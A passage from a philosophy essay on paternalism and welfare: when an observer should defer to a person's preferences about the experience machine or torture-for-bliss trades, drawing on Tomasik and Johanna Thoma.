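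A trial of the experience machine has a different problem. A woman who spent a weekend inside would learn how enjoyable it was, but not what she would be missing without real friends, because she would have believed that her friends there were real.

### When the tests leave the matter open

If an observer still can't tell whether Ord's preference is biased, turning down the trade risks overriding a real value, and arranging it risks acting on an error. One way to compare these risks is to estimate how likely and how bad each mistake would be. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 70% chance that the preference is considered, and that the trade would make Ord 10 units better off if it is and 50 units worse off if it isn't. The expected result is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8, so the observer should turn down the trade. At 90% confidence, the result is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = +4, so the observer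 should arrange it.

The result depends on the numbers used, and the observer's own values can easily affect them. The 50 should represent how bad Ord would judge the harm to be if he saw his mistake. An observer who shares Tomasik's horror of torture may use 5,000 instead, and will then almost never be confident enough to respect Ord's choice.

This is one reason to start with a presumption in favour of the person's own view. Ord knows better than an observer what he enjoys and fears, and he is the one who will live with the result. Tomasik accepts such a presumption. When people say they are glad to be alive rather than unconscious, he thinks we should generally believe them unless we have specific evidence of error.

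The philosopher Johanna Thoma argues in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2020) that economists judging welfare can defer to people's own views of their good without believing that those views are always right. They may defer because they value people's autonomy or doubt their own ability to know better.

People's choices conflict, and Thoma agrees with Infante and colleagues that economists can't resolve the conflict by appealing to hidden, consistent preferences. If these preferences are real mental states, everyone who chooses inconsistently must be acting against their own better judgment, but people facing Allais's gambles don't usually seem to be doing that. If the hidden preferences are only those people *would* have under better conditions, they may not reflect what people care about now.

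Thoma proposes looking at the desires from which people construct their preferences. A woman considering the experience machine may want pleasure, real friends and some control over her life. She combines these desires into a preference only when she has to choose. If she misunderstands how the machine works, her choice may serve her desires badly, and we can call it a mistake by her own standards. If she understands the machine but accepts it in one setting and refuses it in another, her desires may be too vague to settle the choice. Thoma defends Bernheim and Rangel's practice of leaving such cases undecided, because both choices may be reasonable ways of combining the woman's desires.

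Tomasik handles a similar problem differently. He admits that the many ways to work out what a better-informed person would want can give very different results, but he thinks we should pick a plausible one. A preference utilitarian may need a definite answer to weigh one person's interests against another's, but someone advising a single person usually doesn't, and can tell the woman that either choice would be reasonable.

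Thoma also questions her own proposal, which would allow observers to correct people's choice of means. She asks why we should defer to people who are wrong about what is good for them but not to people who are wrong about how to get it. This seems to me a stronger objection to forcing a correction than to offering one.

If a woman refuses the machine because she thinks it will break down, she almost certainly wants to know whether she is wrong. An engineer can show her the safety records and leave the decision to her.

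Asking someone to wait can also be better than refusing them. If the woman waited a month before entering the machine for life, she would lose a month of pleasure, which is little compared with the length of the commitment. Passing moods would have time to fade, and she could talk to people who had decided either way. Waiting is especially valuable here because she couldn't correct a mistake once inside, where she wouldn't remember that there was anything to regret. But if the genie's offer expires at midnight, making someone wait until morning amounts to refusing the offer for them.

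Partial weight is useful when an observer has to add up many people's preferences. If we counted one person's absolute refusal of torture as infinitely strong, preventing even a one-in-a-trillion chance of that torture would outweigh any finite benefit to everyone else, because a tiny fraction of infinity is still infinite. Two such preferences could also conflict. Tomasik mentions a person who wouldn't accept any amount of pleasure in return for an insult to her reputation. If protecting her reputation required torturing the first person, we would have to choose between two infinite preferences, neither larger than the other.

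Tomasik suspects that the person who refuses torture absolutely has misjudged how bad it would be or is unfairly discounting the later bliss. He also doubts that the brain's reactions to torture are infinitely stronger than its reactions to happiness. But he accepts that the person may still refuse after hearing this, and he doesn't want to dismiss that refusal because of a theory about neurons. He therefore treats the preference as finite but so strong that only vast amounts of pleasure could outweigh it.

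We can look for evidence that the preference is finite by asking about risks. Suppose the man who refuses torture whatever the reward would cross a city to see a friend, knowing the trip slightly raises his chance of burning to death in a crash. He seems to accept some risk of agony for an ordinary pleasure. He could reply that he doesn't think about such small risks, or that he ought to stay at home. If he did arrange his life around avoiding such risks, it would be harder to say he had exaggerated.

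Tomasik also notes that hardly anyone says the opposite, that they would accept endless headaches and nausea for one second of some wonderful experience. He takes this as some reason to give suffering more weight than happiness in general. The asymmetry is weak evidence for that if many absolute refusals come from misunderstanding or from discounting the future, as they may have in his survey.

Giving the man's refusal a finite weight when adding up preferences doesn't permit anyone to torture him in return for enough bliss. He has still said no, and the calculation may have underestimated how strongly he objects.
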